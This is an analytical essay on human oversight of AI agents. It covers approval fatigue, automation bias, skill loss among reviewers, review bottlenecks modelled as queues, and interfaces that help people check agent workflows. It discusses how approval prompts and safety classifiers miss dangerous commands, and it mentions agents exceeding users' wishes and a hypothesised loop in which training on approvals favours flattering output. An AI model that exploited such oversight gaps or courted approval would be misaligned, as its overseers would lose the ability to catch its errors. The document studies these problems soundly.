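Bainbridge wrote that nobody can keep up effective attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. She based this claim on experiments by Mackworth, who studied why radar operators in the Second World War missed more signals as their watch went on. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. According to *An investigation of cardiac vagal tone over time*, it was most prominent after 30 minutes of Mackworth's two-hour task, and later researchers found that it could begin within five minutes, depending on the task.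 Bainbridge's claim is stronger than the finding, which is that people detect fewer signals over time.

A reviewer who stops fewer dangerous actions may have become worse at recognising them or less willing to stop anything. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, describe how researchers have separated these explanations since the 1960s with signal detection theory. A standard measure of how well a person tells signals from everything else is:

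*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false alarm rate)

Here *z* converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. For approval prompts, the hit rate is the share of dangerous actions that the reviewer blocks, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless actions they block. Suppose a reviewer blocks 17% of dangerous actions and 3% of harmless ones in the morning, which gives a *d′* of about 0.93. By the afternoon, they block only 5% of dangerous actions. If they still block 3% of harmless ones, *d′* has fallen to 0.24, and they can barely tell the two apart. But if they now block only 0.5% of harmless actions, *d′* is still 0.93. They recognise danger as well as before but need much stronger evidence to block an action. Rest or a clearer prompt might help in the first case, while less pressure to keep the work moving may help in the second.

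Vigilance experiments are an imperfect model of approval prompts. A radar operator watches for a brief signal that may never come, while a reviewer responds to a prompt that stays on the screen and requires an answer.

### Approval prompts as a habit

Security warnings are a closer comparison. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) summarises research from before agents existed, which found that few people read the permissions an app asks for when they install it, and that people tend to accept a consent dialog that looks like familiar boilerplate. With agents, the prompt may also lack the information a person needs to judge the action.

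*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging users' files. User review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, an action ran without a prompt because the user had chosen to approve everything automatically, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, so reading it more carefully would not have helped. For example, a request to run a short setup script looks routine, but the script can contain any code.

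Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they had become less careful over time, and that they clicked through familiar prompts and sometimes skipped review when rushed. It may therefore be a mistake for a product to treat repeated approvals as a sign of growing trust.

### What Claude Code users approve

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the prompts that ask for permission to take an action, but reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. Anthropic takes the high approval rate as a sign that many users click through prompts by reflex.

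The approval rate is weak evidence that reviewers are paying less attention. If 98 of every 100 prompts ask for something harmless that the user wants, a perfect reviewer would approve 98. Someone who rejected three prompts at random would have the same 97% approval rate as someone who read every prompt and found three bad ones. Anthropic's earlier article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported a rate of 93%. The two figures may differ because users have become less careful, because the agent now asks for fewer things they don't want, or because Anthropic measured the rate differently.

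The figure for plans shows that users do reject plans when the decision seems worth their attention, but not that they find errors. A user may reject a plan because they want more detail, prefer another approach or have thought of a new requirement. In He and colleagues' experiment, people trusted flawed plans about as often as sound ones, so users who reject many plans could still be rejecting sound ones and approving flawed ones.

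Users' settings are better evidence that the prompts are a burden. By June 2026, almost half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed. Some of these users may have been working where an agent could do little damage, but they had still decided that the prompts weren't worth answering.

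### The test with 1,053 testers

To test whether people notice a dangerous approval prompt, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no effect, and the vendor recorded each tester's answer.

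Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. Anthropic also gave the same commands to auto mode, in which an automated classifier decides whether an action may run, and it blocked 89%. The published totals imply the following overlap:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

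The testers stopped about 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only about 5% of those it allowed, perhaps because some commands were less obvious to both. At these rates, adding the testers to the classifier would have raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0% to only 89.6%.

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This is the most direct evidence of approval fatigue in people reviewing agents' actions, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Anthropic doesn't report whether it assigned the timing at random. If testers who clicked through quickly completed more prompts, they would be overrepresented among those who saw the command late, which would explain some of the decline. Anthropic also doesn't report how often testers blocked harmless commands,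 so we can't calculate *d′* to tell whether they became worse at recognising danger or less willing to refuse.

Fatigue during the session also explains only a small part of the failure. Even early in the session, about 83% of testers approved the command. They may have carried over a habit of approving prompts from their ordinary work, failed to understand the command, or assumed that the agent had a reason for it. The study recorded only their answers. Asking testers afterwards what they had approved would have helped separate those who hadn't read the prompt from those who had read it and deferred to the agent.

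The setting could have raised or lowered the result. People who know they are taking part in an evaluation may be more careful than usual. But the testers had no project of their own to lose, and Vasconcelos and colleagues found that people check less when less depends on the answer. The 13.6% figure may therefore be too low for a developer whose own files are at risk.

Anthropic published the study to justify a product change, and the comparison favours the classifier because the planted commands were clearly dangerous. When Anthropic tested an earlier version on 52 real cases of its agent exceeding what the user wanted, the classifier missed 17%. Anthropic wrote then that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action. The new test compares the classifier with how users typically approve actions, which is the right comparison for most users but not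 for careful reviewers. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of these, 6.3% of sessions with manual approval contained severe harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users chose their own mode and may have chosen manual approval for riskier work. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post with the same title as Anthropic's, Willison (2026) accepted that constant approval doesn't produce safe behaviour, but pointed to the 11% of commands that the classifier let through. Willison also wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claim to have stopped attacks that hide instructions in the material an agent reads.

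### Automation bias

Automation bias can affect even a fresh, attentive reviewer. Parasuraman and Riley treat overreliance on automation as a form of misuse that can lead to monitoring failures or biased decisions. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice despite having contrary information, from errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the system didn't prompt them. Approving the $900 refund is an error of commission. Failing to check whether the customer has already received a refund, because the agent didn't mention one, is an error of omission.

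Much of the recent evidence comes from studies of doctors. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists classified 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
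|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even very experienced radiologists did much worse when the AI's suggestion was wrong. They had the images in front of them, and the effect appeared within 50 cases, so neither a long shift nor months of lost practice can explain it. The experiment shows that wrong suggestions can mislead radiologists, but not how many errors this causes in a clinic, because the AI was imaginary, no patient depended on the readings, and the suggestions were wrong far more often than a real system's would be.

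Another study in the review tested errors of omission. Ten breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On the cancers the AI missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. The equivalent in a workflow would be a reviewer who looks closely at the steps an agent marks as uncertain and less closely at the rest.

The bias may not be specific to machines. Sánchez describes an experiment in which wrong advice impaired physicians' accuracy about as much when they thought it came from a human expert as when they thought it came from a machine. Training did not fully protect physicians either. In a trial with 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training in AI, those who received some deliberately wrong advice from a language model reasoned less accurately than those who received only unaltered advice. Because all of them were trained,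 the trial did not measure how much the training helped.

A randomised trial in real clinics was more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared the notes of physicians with and without a chatbot's assistance, and found no detectable difference in their diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. The physicians evidently weren't adopting the chatbot's assessments wholesale. But the comparison did not isolate the cases in which the chatbot was wrong, where automation bias causes harm.

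Automation bias may be weaker when reviewers check a single refund amount than when they check a long trace, because people defer more to outputs that are harder to verify. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports this tendency, and Vasconcelos and colleagues' maze experiments also suggested it.

### The argument that oversight degrades the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues combine attention, bias and skill into one argument about agents. Its main steps are:

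1. Agents make costly and sometimes irreversible errors. Testing before release and checking outputs can't catch them all, so people have to assess an agent's actions during the run.
2. This assessment requires attention, an understanding of the agent's current state, critical judgement and knowledge of the task.
3. Extended use of AI weakens these capacities. Routine approvals encourage quick, habitual decisions. People who delegate work have fewer occasions to look for evidence and solve problems, and newcomers may never learn to do the work.
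4. Current agents and workplaces do little to counter this, and often make it worse with repeated prompts, fluent text and pressure to produce more.

They conclude that supervising agents makes people less able to do it, especially in the rare cases that matter most.

The first step shows that something has to check actions during the run, but not that a person has to check all of them. Mitchell and colleagues partly accept this, since their proposed remedies include automated checks. The second step is hard to dispute and resembles the conditions given by Sterz and colleagues. Several examples in earlier sections support the fourth step, such as summaries that left people more confident in wrong answers.

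The argument therefore depends mostly on its third step, which moves from using AI to overseeing it. Writing an essay with a chatbot is a different activity from checking an agent's refund workflow. A developer who spends an hour tracing a fault in an agent's code is practising the skills that oversight needs. Bainbridge argues that knowledge develops through use and feedback, so reviewing should harm skill most when it replaces the work itself and the reviewer rarely learns which approvals were mistakes. Clicking through prompts meets both conditions, though debugging the result may not.

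Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers may train or evaluate agents on whether users approve their work. If tired users approve whatever is fluent and easy to skim, training would favour agents that produce more of it, making careful review even harder. This could happen without any developer intending it. The loop is plausible given what researchers know about models that flatter their users, but Mitchell and colleagues present it as a potential risk and cite no documented case in an agent.

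They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, just as people learned how far to trust search engines. They reply that authorising an agent's actions is different from evaluating search results, and that agents are changing too quickly for people to adjust. They also cite users' own accounts and a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people writing essays with a language model. The study is weaker support, because reduced connectivity while using a tool does not necessarily mean that people have lost the ability to work without it.

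### Skill loss in programming

To test the third step, researchers have to measure what people can do without AI after using it, and account for whether they already had the skill. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that controlled studies mostly involve students and novices, who are still forming their skills, while most people who use AI at work already have the skills they are using. Evidence that AI slows learning therefore doesn't show that it causes experts to lose skills.

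Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, randomly assigned 52 programmers to learn Trio, a Python library unfamiliar to them, with or without an AI assistant. The programmers had 35 minutes for two tasks, then took a quiz without AI that tested whether they understood how the library works, could tell what pieces of code do and could find errors. Shen and Tamkin chose these skills because people need them to supervise AI-written code.

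Anthropic reports that the group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for the group without it. The gap was largest on debugging questions. Programmers without AI ran into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them, which probably taught them how to debug. The AI group wasn't significantly faster.

Scores varied with how people used the assistant. Four programmers who had it write all the code averaged 39%. Seven who asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors averaged 65%. Two who had it write the code and then questioned it until they understood averaged 86%. The groups were tiny and people chose their own approach, so the better learners may simply have asked better questions. The assistant was a chatbot, and Shen and Tamkin expect the loss to be greater with agents, which require less user involvement.

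In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), 29 students with AI scored 89% on a coding assignment, compared with 69% for 26 students without it. On a quiz immediately afterwards about what they had submitted, the AI group scored 41% and the others scored 53%. In the AI group, 48% could accurately recall a line of their own code, compared with 85% of the others. Someone who remembers little of what they submitted will have trouble explaining or correcting it later, although forgetting a line of code is not the same as losing a skill.

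A much larger set of trials found an effect after only 10 to 15 minutes, though with fractions and reading instead of programming. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave some participants an assistant for most of the problems and then removed it without warning. In the second experiment, which analysed 585 people, those who lost the assistant solved 71% of the remaining problems, compared with 77% in the control group. People who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65%, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%, close to the control group. Those who lost the assistant also skipped more problems, so the drop may partly reflect annoyance at losing it. Such a short experiment can't show whether the effect lasts or accumulates.

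### Skill loss in medicine

The best-known evidence about people who already have a skill comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths in the bowel and AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies that experienced doctors in four Polish centres performed without AI, before and after the centres introduced it. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in a smaller share of the later procedures.

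Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors in Norway before they had AI, while they used it and after it was removed. The researchers counted procedures in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. An odds ratio below 1 means that doctors working without AI found these polyps less often than before.

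| | Poland, experienced | Norway, experienced | Norway, inexperienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19 | 6 | 7 |
| Detection before AI | 28.4% | 28.3% | 31.9% |
| Later detection without AI | 22.4% | 27.2% | 36.3% |
| Odds ratio (95% interval) | 0.69 (0.53–0.89) | 0.93 (0.76–1.12) | 1.03 (0.79–1.34) |

The Norwegian study found no significant change in skill, but its result is compatible with a moderate decline because its interval for experienced doctors overlaps with the Polish study's. The Polish doctors were still using AI in other procedures when researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear after people stop using AI. If so, the Polish doctors may have come to expect a prompt and searched less actively without one, which would be a change in attention more than a loss of skill. AI also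 made no clear difference to the experienced Norwegian doctors while they had it, so they may never have relied on it enough for their skill to decline.

Neither study randomly assigned doctors to use AI. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists published objections to the Polish study: the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, the researchers didn't report how long doctors spent looking, and secondary measures such as adenomas per procedure didn't fall significantly. In Norway, some inexperienced doctors performed few procedures in the last phase, and their detection rates could have risen because they had more practice by then.

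### Evidence that AI use can build skill

In some trials, people who studied with AI later did better on tests without it. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) describes one in which 95 undergraduates reviewed construction engineering with lecture slides alone, with an AI assistant, or with an assistant and a structured way of prompting it. On a test without AI, the students with structured prompting scored 0.86 standard deviations higher than those with slides alone, while those who used the assistant without structured prompting scored about the same as the slides group. In another trial it covers, people who had studied with ChatGPT scored 0.67 standard deviations higher on a skills test in virtual reality. People in these trials used AI to study, whereas workers who delegate a task to AI usually want the task finished.

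*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, and looks for a pattern in their practice that suggests AI use. Ordinary users who showed the pattern more strongly tended to improve more slowly, but users on the rosters of elite competitions did not. Among newer competitors who reached a major contest that prohibits AI, those whose practice had shifted more towards the pattern tended to do better in the contest. These are correlations, and the contest finding may be skewed because people whom AI had made worse would have been less likely to qualify.

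Workers' own accounts are mixed too. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53. Many said they could now work outside their speciality, while some worried about losing the deeper skills they needed to write and criticise code. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026) surveyed 331 developers at Microsoft, 37% of whom described taking on work that had been beyond them before. Completing such work with AI doesn't show that they could do or judge it alone. People who have lost the ability to spot certain errors may also not notice the loss.

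The controlled studies thus support Mitchell and colleagues' third step most strongly for people who are still learning and who let AI do the work. The evidence for experienced people is contested, and none of these experiments measured whether months of approving an agent's actions make someone worse at reviewing them. Bainbridge worried that automated plants were relying on operators who had learned their skills by running the process by hand, and that later generations would lack those skills. The same could happen in the shop, where the current manager handled refunds for years before approving an agent's workflow, but a successor may start with the agent.

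## When human review limits the whole system

If the shop manager needs two hours to review a new refund workflow, a model that writes workflows faster doesn't shorten the review. Once the model writes workflows faster than the manager can review them, the manager becomes the bottleneck, the stage that limits the output of the whole process. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026), a paper on AI in software development, connects this to Goldratt's theory of constraints, which holds that speeding up any stage other than the bottleneck doesn't increase total output.

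### How much faster the whole process can get

Suppose that changing the refund workflow used to take ten hours, with eight for writing and testing and two for review. Review took 20% of the original time. If AI makes the rest of the work *s* times faster and review takes as long as before, then:

speed-up = 1 / (0.2 + 0.8/*s*)

Making the writing and testing ten times faster makes the whole process only about 3.6 times faster, and review then takes up 71% of the total time. Making them 100 times faster raises the overall speed-up to 4.8 times. The overall speed-up can never exceed five times, because the two hours of review remain.

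Computer scientists use Amdahl's law to work out how much a program gains from extra processors. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies it to work with AI. Agents take the place of processors, and extra agents can't speed up the parts of a task that are new enough to need human thought. The limit on the overall speedup is lower when AI speeds up only a small part of the work. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) gives the example of a hardware design process in which generating a design takes 20% of the time. Making that stage 20 times faster speeds up the whole process by a factor of only 1.235.

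The formula assumes that each stage waits for the one before. As *Between Spark and Silicon* points out, real work overlaps, so the manager could review one workflow while an agent writes the next. But a manager who needs two hours for each workflow can still approve at most one every two hours, which is five times the original output. To exceed that, the shop would need another reviewer or a quicker way to review. If AI-written workflows are harder to check and review takes three hours instead of two, the limit falls to about 3.3 times the original output.

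The shop could also use agents to get more work done rather than to finish the same work faster. *The Novelty Bottleneck* makes this point about routine tasks, which each need so little human thought that agents can do many more of them in the same time.

### Queues

The speed-up formula covers one workflow at a time. When many arrive, they also have to wait for each other. In a simple model, items arrive at random at an average rate of λ per hour, and one reviewer can handle an average of μ per hour, with review times that also vary at random. The mean time from an item's arrival to its completion is:

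mean time = 1 / (μ − λ)

For a reviewer who can handle six items an hour, each review takes ten minutes on average, but the wait can be much longer:

| Arrivals per hour | Share of time the reviewer is busy | Average items waiting or under review | Mean time to completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 1 | 20 minutes |
| 5 | 83% | 5 | 1 hour |
| 5.5 | 92% | 11 | 2 hours |
| 5.9 | 98% | 59 | 10 hours |

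Items wait even though the reviewer has spare time overall, because random arrivals come in clusters and the reviewer can't use quiet periods to review items that haven't arrived. Variation in review times lengthens the waits. If every review took exactly ten minutes, the mean time from arrival to completed review at five arrivals an hour would be 35 minutes instead of an hour. A queue that mixes one-line approvals with 24-step plans will therefore have longer delays than the average review time suggests.

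Near the limit, small changes in the work have large effects. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) describes a study of 278,790 code review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds with AI-generated code than with human-written code. If that meant 11.8% more time per item, the mean time at five arrivals an hour would rise from one hour to about two hours and 44 minutes. Adding a second reviewer to share the queue at 5.5 arrivals an hour would cut the mean time from two hours to about 13 minutes. The two reviewers would also be idle more than half the time, which a manager trying to save money might see as waste.

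When more than six items arrive an hour, the queue keeps growing. At eight an hour, it grows by about 16 items in an eight-hour day. Something then has to change, and often it is the time spent on each review. A reviewer who spends five minutes on each item instead of ten can handle 12 an hour, and the mean time at eight arrivals an hour falls to 15 minutes. Items took 20 minutes when only three arrived each hour, so anyone who looks only at waiting times will think that review has improved.

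The model fits a shared queue better than it fits one person working with a few agents. An agent that has asked that person a question usually stops working until it gets an answer, so it doesn't keep adding items. The queue stays short while the agents sit idle.

### Delay and hollow approval

An overloaded reviewer can let work wait or give it hollow approval, which means approving it without a real check. Delay is visible because people complain about it, but hollow approval may attract no complaints until something goes wrong. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, uses the term "oversight saturation" for when agents act faster and on a larger scale than their overseers can keep up with. It warns that this can set in long before any particular failure gets through.

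To detect it, they recommend tracking several measures of the reviewer's work. Delay and hollow approval should affect these measures differently as the number of items grows:

| Measure | Delay | Hollow approval |
|---|---|---|
| Age of items in the queue | Rises | Stays low |
| Approvals per hour | Level off | Keep rising |
| Time spent on each item | Stays about the same | Falls |
| Share of items rejected or changed | Stays about the same | Falls |
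| Share of planted errors caught | Stays about the same | Falls |

Most of these measures have innocent explanations. Reviewers may spend less time on each item because they have become more skilled, and reject fewer because the agent has improved. Time on screen can also hide hollow approval if a reviewer opens a plan, leaves it open while away and then approves it without reading it. An organisation can have both problems at once, with items waiting for days and then getting only a glance.

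Planted errors are the most direct test, and Reid and colleagues suggest comparing what reviewers catch under their normal load with what careful review catches when there is enough time. To reliably detect a drop from 80% caught with enough time to 50% under load, the organisation would need about 40 planted errors in each condition. At ten minutes each, 40 errors add nearly seven hours of review to an already overloaded queue.

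When the load exceeds what reviewers can sustain, Reid and colleagues recommend slowing the system down, pausing low-priority agents or adding reviewers. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) proposes a fixed cap for institutions that review AI output where mistakes are very costly. If reviewers have *K* hours in each period and the newly admitted work needs *A* hours, the backlog *Q* becomes:

new *Q* = max(0, old *Q* + *A* − *K*)

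If reviewers have a total of six hours a day for review and new work needs seven, the backlog grows by an hour a day. Reviewers don't have to work faster, so the overload produces a backlog instead of an "invisible collapse of review quality". The institution then has to decide openly whose work waits.

Capping a reviewer's workload doesn't ensure that they review well. In Anthropic's test of dangerous approval prompts, most testers approved the dangerous command even early in the session. Reducing the load can still help if reviewers tire. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) assumes that they do, and in its model, sending people every decision is less safe than sending them fewer.

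### Anthropic's study of its own workforce

In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, the company's economists Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found that by August, agents in interactive sessions there were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. They conclude that human attention has become the bottleneck for what agents produce.

The ratio of agent hours to employee hours depends on how each was counted. *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary of the full study, reports that the count included only sessions that employees started themselves and assumed that each employee worked 40 hours a week. A session that ran three agents in parallel for an hour counted as three hours, so six agent hours are not equivalent to six hours of human work. In the research organisation, the ratio was 19 to one.

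Waiting for human input took up about 80% of the elapsed time in interactive sessions, so agents were working for only about a fifth of it. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, an article in *Fortune*, also describes the figure as a share of session time, although the article's online description gives it as 80% of delays, which would be a different finding.

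Wilmers and colleagues also estimated how long employees would need just to read everything their agents wrote. They assumed a reading speed of 250 words a minute. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, gives the weekly figures for several departments:

| Department | Reading time per week | Share of a 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 hours | 30% |
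| Legal, policy and trust | 26 hours | 65% |
| Finance and accounting | 43 hours | 108% |
| Engineering and research | 424 hours | 1,060% |

For engineering and research, reading about 6.4 million words a week would take 424 hours, but a week has only 168. This estimate assumes a reading speed better suited to ordinary prose than to code or contracts, and checking whether the text is right would take longer.

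Employees responded with what the study calls meta-work, such as writing instructions for agents, planning and reviewing their work, and building dashboards to monitor the agents. Meta-work's share of interactive sessions rose from 10% to 22%, and in infrastructure the share was 29%. An automatic classifier estimated the share from 2,000 one-line chat summaries, so it is a rough measure of what people used Claude for and doesn't show how much of their working day went to meta-work.

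Some of the load came from requests that didn't deserve the attention they got. One engineer compared agents to children who sound equally alarmed whether they want a juice box opened or have cut a finger. *At Anthropic, AI agents wait on people 80% of the time* (Fortin, 2026) retells another case from the study, in which agents kept asking an employee for T-shirts and mugs long after that person's job had changed, because an old document listed them as responsible for company merchandise.

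Despite the bottleneck, output rose sharply. Park reports that engineers were making 5.1 times as many commits (saved sets of code changes) as in December 2025. The study also compared code that the same person committed with and without an agent, in the same month and part of the codebase. Agent-written code was no more likely to be deleted or reversed later.

If people are the bottleneck and output still grew fivefold, review must have become faster or shallower, or moved partly to machines. The deletion and reversal rates are some evidence against a collapse in quality, but they include only problems that someone noticed, and the comparison for deletions covered just 90 days. The company also tripled in size within a year, and engineers chose when to start using agents. Outsiders can't repeat the analysis because Anthropic published only totals and charts.

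### Evidence from code review

Software companies offer a broader test because they usually keep records of review. A developer proposes a change in a pull request, colleagues can comment on it, and someone then merges it into the shared code.

Faros AI, which sells tools for measuring software teams, has published two large comparisons of teams with low and high AI use. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* reports the 2025 figures, and *Agentic Code Review* (Osmani, 2026) reports the March 2026 figures.

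| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Over 10,000 | 22,000 |
| Teams | 1,255 | 4,000 |
| Review time | Up 91% | Median duration up 441.5%, average time roughly doubled |
| Defects | Bugs up 9% | Incidents per pull request up 242.7% |
| Other changes | 98% more pull requests merged, average size up 154% | Merges with no review up 31.3% |

The 2025 figures are consistent with both delay and hollow approval. Reviews took 91% longer, but the average pull request was two and a half times as big. If these averages can be combined this way, reviewers spent about a quarter less time on each line. Some of the review time may have been spent waiting. The effect on quality was less clear. Bugs rose by 9% while merged pull requests nearly doubled, so there were fewer bugs per pull request.

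The 2026 figures look much worse, but they are hard to interpret. The size of the slowdown depends heavily on whether it is measured by the median or the average. Osmani takes the rise in merges without review as a sign that reviewers couldn't keep up. But if the 31.3% refers to the number of such merges and not their share, the rise could be due just to teams merging more pull requests. Osmani notes that Faros has a commercial interest in the results. Teams that adopt AI heavily may also differ from others in ways that affect review and defects, such as being under more pressure to release quickly.

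*Beyond Code Generation* (2026) describes an analysis by Demirer, Musolff and Yang of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where people store and share code. After developers adopted autonomous agents, commits rose by an estimated 180%, projects by 50% and releases by 30%. *Beyond Code Generation* interprets this as the bottleneck moving to later stages, which include testing and integration as well as human review. Releases may also have risen less because users didn't want that many more new versions. Developers may also split their work into smaller commits when they use agents, which would increase the number of commits.

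Public projects on GitHub show less sign of delay. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) looked at pull requests from about May 2025 onwards and found that agents' were less likely than people's to be reviewed, although the gap narrowed over time. Agents' pull requests also had a shorter median time to merge in every month. *How AI Coding Agents Communicate* (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests written by agents and found that only 22% (7,408) received feedback from a reviewer.

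Some of this is probably approval without real review, but the records can't show how much. A developer who has checked an agent's code before opening a pull request may merge it without writing a comment, and developers may give agents simpler changes. Nor does a comment prove that a person read the code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites research in which automated agents did a substantial part of the reviewing, while people often steered the agent instead of checking the code independently.

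The company data suggest that review has slowed as AI use has grown, and the public data show that a lot of agent-written code gets no recorded feedback. Neither shows how many errors a more careful reviewer would have caught. All of this evidence is about code, where automatic tests can catch some of what reviewers miss. Refund workflows and contracts have fewer such checks.

### Whether the bottleneck matters

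An idle agent isn't necessarily a problem, because it costs little or nothing while it waits for a reply, whereas a waiting employee still draws a salary. Hochstein notes that Anthropic's study doesn't cover whether keeping agents busy matters to the business.

The share of time agents spend waiting also depends on how many a person starts. Suppose each agent works for eight minutes and then needs an answer that takes the manager two minutes. Five agents keep the manager constantly busy, and each waits 20% of the time. With 20 agents, each gets an answer only every 40 minutes and waits 80% of the time. The 15 extra agents increase waiting without changing the total amount of work done. Anthropic's 80% could partly reflect employees who start more agents than they can attend to, and it could also reflect employees who are in meetings.

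Agents also wait for things other than people. Blahunka (2026), in *My AI coding agents spend most of their time waiting*, timed an overnight run in which coding agents built 11 features for an iPhone app, with another agent approving the plans and merging the code. No person was managing the run, but the model was working for only 26% of the 14.6 hours. This figure isn't comparable with Anthropic's 80% because tests and builds were counted separately from the model's work. After a few changes, the next run produced twice as many features. Hiring more reviewers would not fix delays like these.

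How long useful work waits matters more than how long agents sit idle. A customer whose refund is stuck in the queue loses something even if the idle agent costs nothing, and so does a company that can't release a security fix. Anthropic's figures show that agents waited, but not how much harm the waiting caused.

Anthropic is also unusual because its employees build the product they use, and one described an "eternal pressure" to move fast and use Claude for everything. Wilmers and colleagues think Anthropic could be an early sign of what will happen elsewhere, which may be truer of software companies than of a shop. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on 66 interviews at 58 other companies that use Claude, and reports that the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles and workplaces around AI. Interviews can show whether other companies have trouble with review, but they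 are a poor way to measure how long agents wait, and these companies are all Anthropic's customers.

Nobody needs to read everything an agent writes, because it may produce thousands of words while trying out ideas that it later drops. Osmani argues that the right amount of review depends on how much damage a mistake could do, how long the code will last and how many people need to understand it. A prototype that a few people will try for a week needs far less review than a payment system. So not all of the estimated 424 hours of reading is necessary. But engineers still have to leave most of the text unread, and they need a way to choose what to read without having read the rest.

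Review can make a system safer partly by slowing it down. Suppose an agent misreads a currency and overpays every refund to a foreign customer. If it can issue 600 of these refunds an hour and the error is found after two hours, the shop has made 1,200 wrong payments. If a manager has to approve each payment and can handle six an hour, the shop has made 12. The delay limits the damage even if the manager approves every payment without looking, although a rate limit in the software would do the same, cost less and be less tedious.

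Delay protects the shop only if someone can discover an error in the meantime, or if the delay limits how much can go wrong before someone does. A plan that waits three days and then gets a ten-second glance is no safer than one that gets the glance immediately. But an hour's wait may be reasonable for an irreversible payment if it allows a real check.

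## Interfaces that make workflows easier to understand and change

An hour's wait helps only if the manager can check the payment in that time. A better interface could help the manager do so by making the workflow easier to understand, judge or change, while leaving the decision with the manager. Researchers have built many such interfaces, but they have more often measured whether people like them than whether people catch more errors with them.

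### Dividing an analysis into steps

Early chat tools for data analysis gave people long answers to check all at once. *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition* (Kazemitabaar, Grossman and colleagues, 2024) reports a study of 15 people who analysed data with ChatGPT and a plug-in that ran its code. Replies averaged 24 lines of code and 134 words of interpretation. People lost track of the model's assumptions, and 36 of their 301 prompts corrected them.

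The researchers built two alternatives with GPT-4 Turbo, which is much less capable than today's models. Both list the model's assumptions in ordinary language, and users can edit these assumptions before the model writes the code that depends on them.

- Stepwise divides the task into small goals. The user edits the assumptions and actions for one goal, then sees its code and output before the next goal appears.
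- Phasewise covers the whole task in three phases: assumptions about the data and the output, a plan, and the code.

One test task was to find the five highest-rated Nivea products in a shop's catalogue. The catalogue listed several Nivea sub-brands, which the AI tended to miss. In Phasewise, a user can check and correct the assumptions about the brand column before any code exists. In an ordinary chat, the user would have to work out from the code how the model had treated the brands.

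Eighteen experienced analysts each did two tasks with Stepwise, two with Phasewise and two with an ordinary chat. Every task had two problems that the AI failed to solve without help. The analysts felt more in control with Stepwise and Phasewise than with the chat, and found it easier to correct the AI and verify its work. But in 31 of the 108 tasks, they said they had finished when an error remained, even though they knew that finding the AI's mistakes was their job. They needed 13 hints about missed errors with the chat, 10 with Phasewise and 8 with Stepwise, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Average task times ranged from about nine minutes with the chat to eleven with Phasewise, and this difference wasn't significant either.

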